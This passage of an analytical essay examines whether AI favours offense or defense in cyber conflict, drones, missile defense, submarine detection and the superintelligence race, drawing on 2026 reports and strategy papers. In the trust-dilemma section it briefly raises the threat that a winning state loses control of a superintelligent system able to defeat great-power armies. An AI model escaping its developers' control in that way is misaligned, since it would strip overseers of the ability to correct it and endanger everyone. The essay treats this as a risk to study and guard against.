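The results of 2026 support the second half of his argument better than the first. In February, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by May a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. The model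 rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

But attackers can use the same ability to recognize patterns. Writing an exploit for a known flaw also seems to take little deception, since Kimi K3.1 Pro could usually do it. Hiding in a network for months or fooling an employee takes more deception, and Moonshot's test didn't measure either. Suspected Chinese state hackers have already used an Anthropic coding tool in a campaign against about 30 organizations, according to SC Media. Maschmeyer could still be right that defenders gain more from AI, but not because it is of little use to attackers.

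A defender gains from finding a flaw only by repairing it. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that searching has become easy to scale up and that the slow steps are now confirming, ranking and patching flaws. In the example with ten flaws, where both sides found 90 percent of them, the chance of a break-in was 61 percent when the defender repaired everything it found. If the defender repairs only a third of what it finds, the chance is above 99 percent. AI can also write patches, but people still have to check them and install them on every machine.

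CSET's conditional answer therefore fits the evidence better than the general claim that AI favors defense. A large company that can patch its own servers overnight may gain a lot from AI, while a hospital with old, unmaintained equipment may only become easier to attack.

### Controlling who gets the model

If neither the model nor its training data separates attack from defense, a developer can try to choose who uses the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it restricted to security researchers under Project Glasswing, as Willison noted. The purpose was to let defenders look for flaws first. The model remained just as capable of attack, and Anthropic relied on those users to report the flaws they found.

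A head start of this kind doesn't last long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder. To repair 3,900 severe flaws in that time, maintainers would have to fix about 560 to 980 a month. Anyone running the next open model could find the flaws they missed.

Developers can also monitor how people use a model and block suspicious requests. Anthropic acknowledged that blocking would hinder legitimate research and some defensive work. A security team that asks for an exploit to test its own server may send almost the same request as a criminal trying to break into it. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know who they are and which machines they are allowed to test.

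Restricting access to a model may reduce crime but do little to reassure a foreign government. If an American company gives a powerful model for finding software flaws only to chosen partners, officials in Beijing have to consider that American intelligence agencies might use it too. Officials in Washington would have the same concern about a Chinese model.

A government could offer better evidence of its posture by reporting flaws in software that its rivals also use. Each repair would remove one of its own ways to attack, so an aggressor would give up a lot by reporting everything it found. But a government that finds 1,000 flaws and reports 990 gives up very little if the other ten let it into the networks it most wants to enter. Its rivals could confirm all 990 repairs and still not know how many flaws it had kept secret.

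## Drones, missile defense and submarine detection

Physical weapons should be easier to classify than exploits, because an inspector can count them and measure how far they travel. But AI can change what a drone, interceptor or underwater sensor can do without changing how it looks. The effect on a rival also depends on what the rival needs to protect. A system that only guards its owner's territory may still weaken the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

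### Crossing ground under drones

Along the front in Ukraine, small drones watch the ground on both sides and attack almost anything that moves. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a "kill zone" of about 20 to 40 kilometers where movement is difficult. By some estimates, drones cause more than 90 percent of Russian casualties. In the first half of 2026, Russia probably suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian one, up from two or three for much of the war. Its main offensives gained 50 to 90 meters a day, compared with the 3,000 to more than 7,000 meters a day that armies advanced in the opening weeks of 2022.

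Ukrainian drone operators say that Russian units infiltrating on foot lose 14 of every 15 soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. If such a unit crosses 20 kilometers at constant risk, it loses about 13 percent of its remaining soldiers in each kilometer. At that rate, about four in 15 would survive 10 kilometers, but only one in 225 would survive 40. Cheap drones with a longer range therefore help the defender a great deal.

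The operators have reason to exaggerate, and drones are only part of the explanation. CSIS also blames poor Russian training and tactics, and says the American company SpaceX probably made Russia's problems worse by limiting its access to the Starlink satellite network. Ukraine's own attacks are better evidence that the defense has the advantage. Its most significant counterattack of early 2026 also advanced only about 90 meters a day, even though Ukraine had the better drones by then.

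AI's main contribution so far has been to make drones harder to jam. A drone that a person steers by radio is usually lost if the enemy blocks the signal. The Hornet, an attack drone that costs about $6,000 and can fly 150 kilometers, uses onboard AI to recognize targets, reject decoys and steer itself through the last part of its flight.

The Hornet also shows how hard it is to classify such a weapon as offensive or defensive. It helps Ukraine defend itself by destroying the trucks that supply Russian attackers. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine was using the same kind of strike to prepare its own attacks. Ukrainian forces destroyed air defenses, cut supply roads and won temporary control of the air over a small area, which gave cover for armored vehicles to advance. In March 2026,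 some got 19 kilometers behind earlier Russian positions. Russia had taken Pokrovsk in a similar way, using drones over 22 months to cut off supplies to the city's defenders.

So the defense currently has a large advantage on this front, but the drones that provide it are also useful for attack. In Jervis's table, this combination means that a security dilemma remains, but it may be possible for both sides to be safe.

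### Cheap interceptors

Russia also sends long-range drones against Ukrainian cities. These drones can't take territory, but they can exhaust a country that shoots them down with expensive missiles. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a much cheaper method, ramming or blowing up a drone with another drone. Bringing down one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

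If an attacking drone costs $100,000, the cost ratio k is 0.02 with the cheapest interceptor and 40 with the most expensive. The true figure for cheap interceptors is higher, because they have a short range and the defender doesn't know which city the drones will attack. If Ukraine had to keep ten interceptors in different places for each drone that arrived, defense would still be cheaper, with k at 0.2 before counting radars and crews.

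This advantage can disappear within weeks. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compared the number of drones Russia launched each week with the number Ukraine stopped. By May, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, and Russia's attacks declined after a week with 2,500 launches. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped fell. By the end of September, the defense had partly recovered. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reported that Ukraine had shot down or jammed 84 percent of the jet drones in one raid.

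Governments that set force limits in May assuming k was 0.2 would have had to renegotiate them in July. Drexler would reply that governments should build enough defenses to hold even when k rises, but large numbers of an interceptor are of little use if it is too slow to catch its target.

### Whether limits could mark a drone as defensive

Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, explained that designers can add autonomy to virtually any weapon, so its effect on the offense-defense balance depends on which uses matter most. He wrote that autonomous weapons might favor the defense because defensive ones may be cheaper, as they don't need to move, and because a defender can more easily arrange the surroundings to confuse an attacker's machines. But a government may be more willing to start a war if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

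A state that wanted to reassure its neighbors could accept limits on its drones. The times in this table are rough estimates of how long the state would need to break each limit.

| Limit | How the owner could remove it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps the drone near its base | Load different software | Minutes to hours |
| Bases far from the border | Move the drones by truck or ship | Hours to days |
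| A small battery | Carry the drones closer to the target or fit larger batteries | Days to weeks |
| An airframe too small for a large battery or warhead | Build a different model | Months, or less if civilian factories can switch over |

Short range is weaker evidence that a weapon is defensive for a drone than for a fighter aircraft, because a drone can easily be carried close to its target. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases, some of them thousands of miles from the front, with drones that its agents had smuggled close to the bases in trucks. *The Arsenal of Autonomy* (Hanacek and Richards) notes that the operation used off-the-shelf frames and consumer batteries. An inspector who tested the drones beforehand would have correctly found that they could not fly far, even though they could be used to attack distant bases.

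AI is also removing drones' dependence on pilots. A piloted drone can go only as far as its radio link allows, and each one needs its own trained pilot. A country with 100,000 drones and 2,000 pilots could therefore fly only 2,000 drones at once. If the drones steer themselves, the number of pilots is no longer a guide to how large an attack the country could launch.

Interceptor drones can help an army invade, even though they look like the best candidates for a purely defensive drone because they attack only other aircraft. An advancing army has to clear enemy drones from the air above it, and interceptors can do that. They would protect an invasion much as Egypt's antiaircraft missiles did in 1973. Interceptors that work only from fixed launchers and radars around a city would be more reassuring, because they could not follow an army.

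### The Taiwan Strait

A limit on a weapon's range can reveal much more about whether it is defensive when the sea separates two rivals. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A drone with a 50-kilometer range, launched from Taiwan's coast, can hit an approaching fleet but can't reach the mainland, and Taiwan has no army capable of carrying it there.

War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026) describes a hypothetical defense of this kind in 2029. In its scenario, autonomous underwater vehicles damage Chinese troop transports 80 kilometers from the coast. Hundreds of cheap attack drones then approach the fleet from all directions, mixed with decoys and cruise missiles. According to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*, Taiwan wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 uncrewed boats under a proposed special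 defense budget of about $40 billion.

In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assessed this strategy with four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment. They concluded that drones can improve Taiwan's position by increasing an invader's losses, complicating its supply and making the outcome of a war harder to predict before it starts.

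Cogan and Panda wrote that this advantage depends on Taiwan buying drones at a reasonable cost, continuing to produce them under pressure, changing its military doctrine and overcoming Chinese countermeasures. They described the balance in the strait as dynamic because drones shorten the time each side has to adapt. The air war over Ukraine in 2026 supports them on this point.

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, said he didn't think drones would change the military balance between China and Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China*, 2026). China can build far more drones than Taiwan can. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers could convert civilian factories to make almost a billion armed drones a year. At that rate, they would match Taiwan's planned purchase in under two hours.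 Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, they would match it in about a week.

Many of those drones would be small civilian models that can't fly across the strait. China would need larger and more expensive ones, or ships to carry the small ones, and the ships would be targets. Geography therefore still favors Taiwan, but less than comparing one drone with one ship suggests.

A verified limit on range would show that Taiwan's drones could not attack the mainland, but it would do little to settle the dispute, because China's main objection to a well-defended Taiwan is that China could not take control of it.

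### What AI adds to missile defense

A missile defense has to detect a launch, predict the missile's path, tell the warhead from any decoys and send an interceptor to meet it, all within minutes. Faster computing helps with each step. The United States plans to put some of that computing in space. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces the proposed orbital data centers to Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era design for small interceptors in orbit.

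Time matters most for space-based interceptors, which are satellites designed to ram a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose a missile burns for three minutes, and the system takes one minute to detect the launch and choose an interceptor. An interceptor traveling at 6 kilometers per second can cover 720 kilometers in the remaining two minutes. A circle with that radius covers about 1/310 of the earth's surface. Because satellites keep moving, a country would need about 310 interceptors, spread evenly around the earth, to have one in range at any moment.

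If AI cut the delay to 30 seconds, an interceptor could reach 900 kilometers and the country would need only about 200, a reduction of more than a third. The attacker would still have the easier task, because if it launched ten missiles at once from the same area, the defender would need about 2,000 interceptors. Designers can lower these numbers by concentrating the orbits over likely launch sites, but the defender would still have to buy many interceptors for each additional missile.

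AI could make a larger difference by recognizing decoys. Suppose 100 warheads arrive among 900 decoys, and the defender has 100 interceptors that never miss. If the defender can't tell warheads from decoys, it will destroy about ten warheads. If AI correctly rules out 90 percent of the decoys, 190 objects remain and the same interceptors will destroy about 53 warheads.

Improving a missile defense system's software requires no new interceptors. The 1972 ABM Treaty relied on a limit of 100 interceptors. Satellites could help check that number by observing the launchers, but they could not observe a software improvement.

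### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, the director of the program, called Golden Dome, described a narrower priority in September 2026. The first stage, due in 2028, will combine existing systems to stop attacks by states such as North Korea and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, will use newer technology such as directed energy.

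The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do everything in the original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein estimated that his program would cost $185 billion over 10 years. The two estimates are probably for different systems, but outsiders can't easily compare them because the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office.

The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Scoles noted in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the vast constellation does not yet exist. Work on the program continues with fiscal year 2026 money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

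Russia and China object to the American missile shield mainly because it could support a first strike. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* recounts their joint statement of May 2025, in which they said that the United States could attack first and then use its defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike".

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival's shield can stop 50. If the country launches them all, 250 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the warheads, only 45 remain, and the shield can stop them all. A shield that would stop only a small share of a full attack may therefore matter a great deal to a government that fears a first strike.

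That government could respond by building more warheads, but it would need about 333 more for 50 more to survive a loss of 85 percent. It could instead protect the warheads it has. If half of the original 300 survived, 100 of those 150 would get through. Protection is cheaper here and threatens the rival less, but a frightened government may do both.

According to CSIS, Chinese and Russian analysts doubt that Golden Dome will work but see it as evidence of American hostility. Both countries will probably expand programs they already have. Russia is counting on weapons such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range nuclear torpedo to get past any shield, and China is likely to continue its nuclear buildup and its work on hypersonic missiles. Both countries may change their forces before the system takes shape, and may do so even if a later president cancels it.

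Defensive concerns only partly explain these reactions. Air University (2025) observed that Chinese criticism leaves out China's rapid expansion of its own missile forces and its reluctance to join arms control talks. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* adds that both governments would object to strong American defenses even without interceptors in space. It argues that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends largely on how it is used, and recommends that the United States explain its intentions and commit to talks. But a government that fears a first strike has to plan for how the United States could use the shield, whatever its stated purpose.

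### Finding missiles before launch

Chinese and Russian analysts also worry about American plans to disable missiles before launch. China and Russia keep some missiles on trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. AI can search satellite images for these trucks far faster than people can. Finding them would also require telling real trucks from decoys, and the Hornet has shown an early form of that ability in Ukraine.

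Finding a mobile launcher is easier than hitting it. Suppose a launcher drives away at 40 kilometers an hour after a satellite photographs it, analysts take 30 minutes to find it in the image, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometers of where it was photographed, an area of about 5,000 square kilometers. If AI cut the analysis to one minute, the area would shrink to about 1,340 square kilometers. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missile's flight time, which faster analysis can't shorten. Satellites that could follow the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight would threaten the launcher much more.

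### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are safer than missile trucks because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Searchers rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Other instruments can detect the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, but only at short range.

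AI can help detect submarines by learning to pick their faint sounds out of the noise of waves, ships and animals. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that it and the U.S. Navy had demonstrated an AI sonar system that crews can quickly retrain and update over the air. The company did not compare the system's detection range with that of existing sonar in its announcement.

AI can also combine data from different kinds of sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 20 million square kilometers of ocean, divided into 200,000 squares. A sensor that detects 80 percent of submarines and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of squares will find eight submarines and produce 2,000 false alarms. If the searcher adds a second, equally good sensor and counts only the squares that both flag, the search will find about six submarines and produce 20 false alarms.

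This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A passing ship, or a decoy built for the purpose, may set off both. With 200 decoys in the water that set off both sensors, the searcher would have about 220 false alarms to investigate.

An attacker also has to find all the submarines at about the same time and keep track of them until it strikes. If it has a 90 percent chance of tracking each of ten submarines, its chance of tracking all ten is 35 percent. Even at 99 percent each, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10 percent, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

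### How long submarines can stay hidden

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined technologies that might make submarines easy to find, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

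Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also concluded that better algorithms can't fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, because a system set to catch fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. Passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better processing, and nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Warming seas may help them hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels as the oceans change and found shorter detection ranges in most of the areas it covered.

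Other experts expect the opposite. David Stupples, an electronic engineer at City St George's in London, argues that AI is making the ocean transparent and that submarines will no longer move unseen. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans* that submarines now under construction may be unable to avoid detection in the 2050s, when they will still be in service. Horowitz (2026) told a U.S. congressional commission that Chinese underwater drones could become a growing challenge, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. That is a serious problem for attack submarines, but missile submarines can stay in the open ocean.

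This disagreement comes partly from different time periods and partly from different assumptions about the pace of research. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a scenario, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's planned missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. AI could contribute by helping researchers discover better superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical at sea.

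If research sped up tenfold, a threat that would otherwise take 30 years to develop could take three. But engineers would also use AI to make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing, and testing sensors at sea takes time. The pessimists' argument holds only if AI helps those searching for submarines substantially more than those hiding them. Sanchez's and Stefanick's evidence suggests that this has not happened so far.

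Stefanick adds that the same technology is often better at protecting submarines than at hunting them. China and Russia keep their submarines in defended waters near home, called bastions, where they can place sensors, mines and underwater drones to detect American attack submarines. The United States would have to install and maintain its sensors in the same waters, far from its own bases and under attack.

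If one side nevertheless learned to find all the other's submarines, offense would gain a large advantage. As long as each side could still distinguish submarine hunters from forces that only protect submarines, there would be no security dilemma in Jervis's scheme, but aggression would be possible. If the same sensors did both jobs, states would be in the world he calls doubly dangerous. An underwater network that a government built to protect its own missile submarines would then give its rival reason to fear for the rival's submarines.

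The location of submarine sensors can help somewhat in telling offense from defense. Britain is developing Atlantic Bastion, a network of sensors and uncrewed vessels to guard against submarines. Fixed sensors in the Atlantic pose little danger to Russian missile submarines that stay in the Barents Sea. Mobile sensors would be more worrying, because Britain could move them there.

### Defending territory and preserving retaliation

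Jervis's first test for a defensive force is whether it keeps others out without being able to enter their land. In nuclear matters, a rival also needs to know whether the force would prevent it from retaliating. The same system can be defensive by one of these tests and not by the other.

| System | Could it help take territory? | Could it weaken a rival's retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interceptors against drones around a city | No | No |
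| Small attack drones | Yes, with an army | Yes, if someone carries them near bombers or launchers |
| Missile defenses covering a whole country | Not directly | Yes |
| AI that finds mobile missile launchers | Not directly | Yes |
| Underwater sensors near the owner's bases | No | Little |
| Underwater sensors near a rival's bases | Not directly | Yes |

Russia had been using some of the bombers at the bases Ukraine struck in Operation Spiderweb to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine was defending itself by destroying them. The same types of aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack also reduced Russia's nuclear forces. Russia could still retaliate with its submarines and land-based missiles, but a country that relied mainly on bombers might have seen the same attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

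This is a problem for Drexler's plan. Suppose two nuclear powers agree that each may build as many verified defensive systems as it likes, and inspectors correctly confirm that none of one side's missile interceptors could strike a target on the ground. If that side still has accurate nuclear missiles, the interceptors may leave its rival less safe than before.

The rival would need to know how many of its warheads would survive a first strike, and how many of those would get past the interceptors, to judge whether it was safe. The two governments could limit the number of interceptors and keep them near missile fields, where they would protect their owner's ability to retaliate instead of blocking the rival's retaliation. They would also have to limit how well the software recognizes decoys, because an update could make the same interceptors much more effective. That limit would be unusually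 hard to verify. The owner would have to let inspectors test the software against realistic decoys, and a rival that learned which ones the software mistook for warheads could use them in an attack.

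## Whether AI programs themselves can be told apart

A missile interceptor is recognizably a weapon, even if its software is hard to inspect, but an AI program may not look military at all. The same model might help a company design medicines, an army plan its supplies and an intelligence agency break into foreign networks. A government watching a rival train such a model has to ask whether it is civilian or military and, if military, whether it is for defense or attack.

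Jervis's theory deals only with defense and attack. Dual-use distinguishability is a separate question about how easily others can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Hickey (2024) argued in *The GPT Dilemma* that this question has to come first. It is hard to say what it would mean for a warehouse of computer chips to be offensive or defensive.

But learning that a program is civilian reassures a rival only if civilian progress adds little to military power. Hickey suggested measuring this as the ratio of military improvement to civilian improvement. If a year's work makes a country's AI 50 percent better at civilian tasks and 5 percent better at military ones, the ratio is 0.1. If the military improvement is 45 percent, the ratio is 0.9, and a rival has almost as much to fear from a civilian program as from a military one. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low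 because models were too unreliable for many military tasks, but he expected the barriers to fall.

General ability also makes it harder to show that a military system has a narrow purpose. Hickey cites Aegis, an American missile defense system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. A more general model that predicted the paths of medium-range missiles might also predict those of longer-range ones. The interceptors would still need rebuilding, so the hardware would reveal something about the system's purpose.

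### Detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They argued that it depends on both distinguishability and integration, which is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology.

Distinguishability determines how much inspectors need to see. It depends on whether military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration determines how much inspectors would learn that is unrelated to the agreement. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's tanks, but one at a drone factory might learn how to sabotage the host's whole supply of military drones and might copy a valuable battery design.

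To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the industrial era. They rated each one as high or low on each of the two dimensions and examined successful and failed attempts at agreement. Some ratings changed over time, so there were 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. States often reached agreements but restricted inspections or did without them |
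| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. States reached almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

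Some of these groups are very small, and Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, so the individual cases are more convincing than the totals. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. But satellites and relations between the two governments had also improved, so the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets may not be the only reason for the agreement.

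The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while their talks on antisatellite weapons were making no progress. The Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the proposed ban, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Because the same governments held both sets of talks in the same years, the difference in technology may help explain the different results, though the governments may also have wanted missile limits more.

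Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Their evidence is indirect, because they studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out semiconductors and high-performance computers, although they would have rated both as hard to distinguish and widely used. They explained that including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because states have had little reason to limit them. Their prediction about AI therefore extends a pattern found in weapons to a technology that resembles electricity in many ways. A government that feared a rival's AI enough might also accept inspections that it would refuse for a lesser danger.

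In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Vaynman and Volpe proposed making military AI easier to recognize. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards for it, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. Separate hardware might help even against a state that wanted to cheat, since inspectors could look for it, but a watermark would help much less because the state could leave it off.

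### Chips, data centers and models

Hickey rated AI's training data low for distinguishability, its algorithms very low, and its computing power low to medium. Computing power scored best because other countries can at least find it. The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML makes and sells to few buyers. Large data centers use enormous amounts of electricity and water and give off heat that satellites can detect.

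But finding a data center does not show what it is for. Daley placed frontier computing, the computing used for the most advanced AI, between missile silos and biotechnology. Others can observe a cluster of thousands of chips because it is a physical installation, like a silo. Yet the same cluster may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

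| Part of an AI program | How well others can tell what it is for | What an inspection might also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Poorly, since most have many uses | The size and weak points of the computing industry |
| Large data centers | They are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | How fast the country can mobilize computing, and which sites do secret work |
| Data and algorithms | Poorly, although data for specialized training says more | A company's most valuable methods |
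| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Poorly if the model is general | The model itself, which fits in a file that someone could copy |
| AI inside a weapon | The weapon is usually recognizable, but its owner can change the software | The weapon's vulnerabilities |

Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on specialized material, makes weights especially hard to classify. A company might spend months training a general model, which an army could then adapt to satellite images at a small fraction of the cost. An inspector who examined the original training data would find nothing military in it. The fine-tuning data would reveal far more, but the army could create it after the inspector left.

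### The race as a security dilemma

A state may build advanced AI to protect its networks, strengthen its economy and avoid depending on a rival. The rival sees chips and data centers that could also support a bid for domination, so it builds more of its own.

The stakes would be highest if the race led to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some strategists believe it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including a way around nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argued that it would not, because nobody can test a disarming strike against a real nuclear power in advance, and the defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and vary its plans at random. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller pointed out that a government that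 wrongly expected its rival to gain such an advantage might still attack to prevent it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states would disable a rival's threatening superintelligence project, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Expecting this, no state would openly bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

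The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on a laboratory's messages, then secretly corrupt a training run so that the model performs poorly. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centers and, finally, threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this balance already exists because AI projects are hard to protect. A data center deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

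*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states keep data centers vulnerable and put them far from cities. It compares this to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers open to retaliation. By the same logic, a bunker around a data center would be an offensive measure, because it would let the owner finish a threatening project without interference.

Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, replied in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, but sabotage works only before the rival finishes, so it creates the pressure to move first that Jervis feared. Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

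Even fairly good intelligence would produce many mistaken attacks. Suppose one of a rival's 20 large AI projects is a bid for domination. If analysts identify such a bid 90 percent of the time but also misjudge 10 percent of ordinary projects, they will on average flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about two of every three attacks would hit an ordinary project. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that states would need to tell the two kinds apart, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Their strategy therefore also depends on making AI programs distinguishable.

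Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader for simplicity:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. He gave this a probability of 70 percent.
2. If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. He gave this 60 percent.
3. If that happens, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He gave this 60 percent as well.

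Multiplying these guesses gives a probability of about 25 percent, and raising each by ten points would bring it to 39 percent. Delaney also replied to Mazarr's point about the missing threshold. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot them down, but the uncertainty still restrains them. A government could similarly use small acts of sabotage to show where its limits lie before trying anything worse. That would work only if the victim could tell who had attacked it and understood the message.

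### A trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but they argue that the power that makes it worth racing for also makes the race too dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop it. The winner might lose control of a system that can defeat the armies of great powers. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country.

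They therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one-ninth, about 11 percent. Even poor inspections might give a state that much confidence.

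The required confidence depends heavily on what winning alone is worth.

| Value of being the only state to race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Drexler's payoffs also make winning alone slightly better than cooperating, so he disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about the basic form of the problem. The disagreement is mainly about how likely the winner is to suffer a disaster of its own. A leader who thinks the control problem is nearly solved and is not worried about concentrated power at home will value winning at much more than 2.

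Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows what inspections would have to achieve. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would then build it. If inspections cut the chance of China building it from 20 percent to 5, the same government would hold back.

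Katzke and Futerman accept Vaynman and Volpe's theory and agree that states probably cannot control AI in general. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centers. No economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed, so inspections would expose little, especially if states trained such models away from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

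Their claim is more plausible for a secret government project in the desert than for a company that releases a better model every few months. The company's next model might be only a better commercial product, or it might begin to automate AI research and lead to superintelligence, and the two would look much the same from outside. Their argument also does not apply to a government that expects AI's military benefits to arrive gradually, since such a government can compete without believing that anyone will win outright.

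### Restraint and resilience

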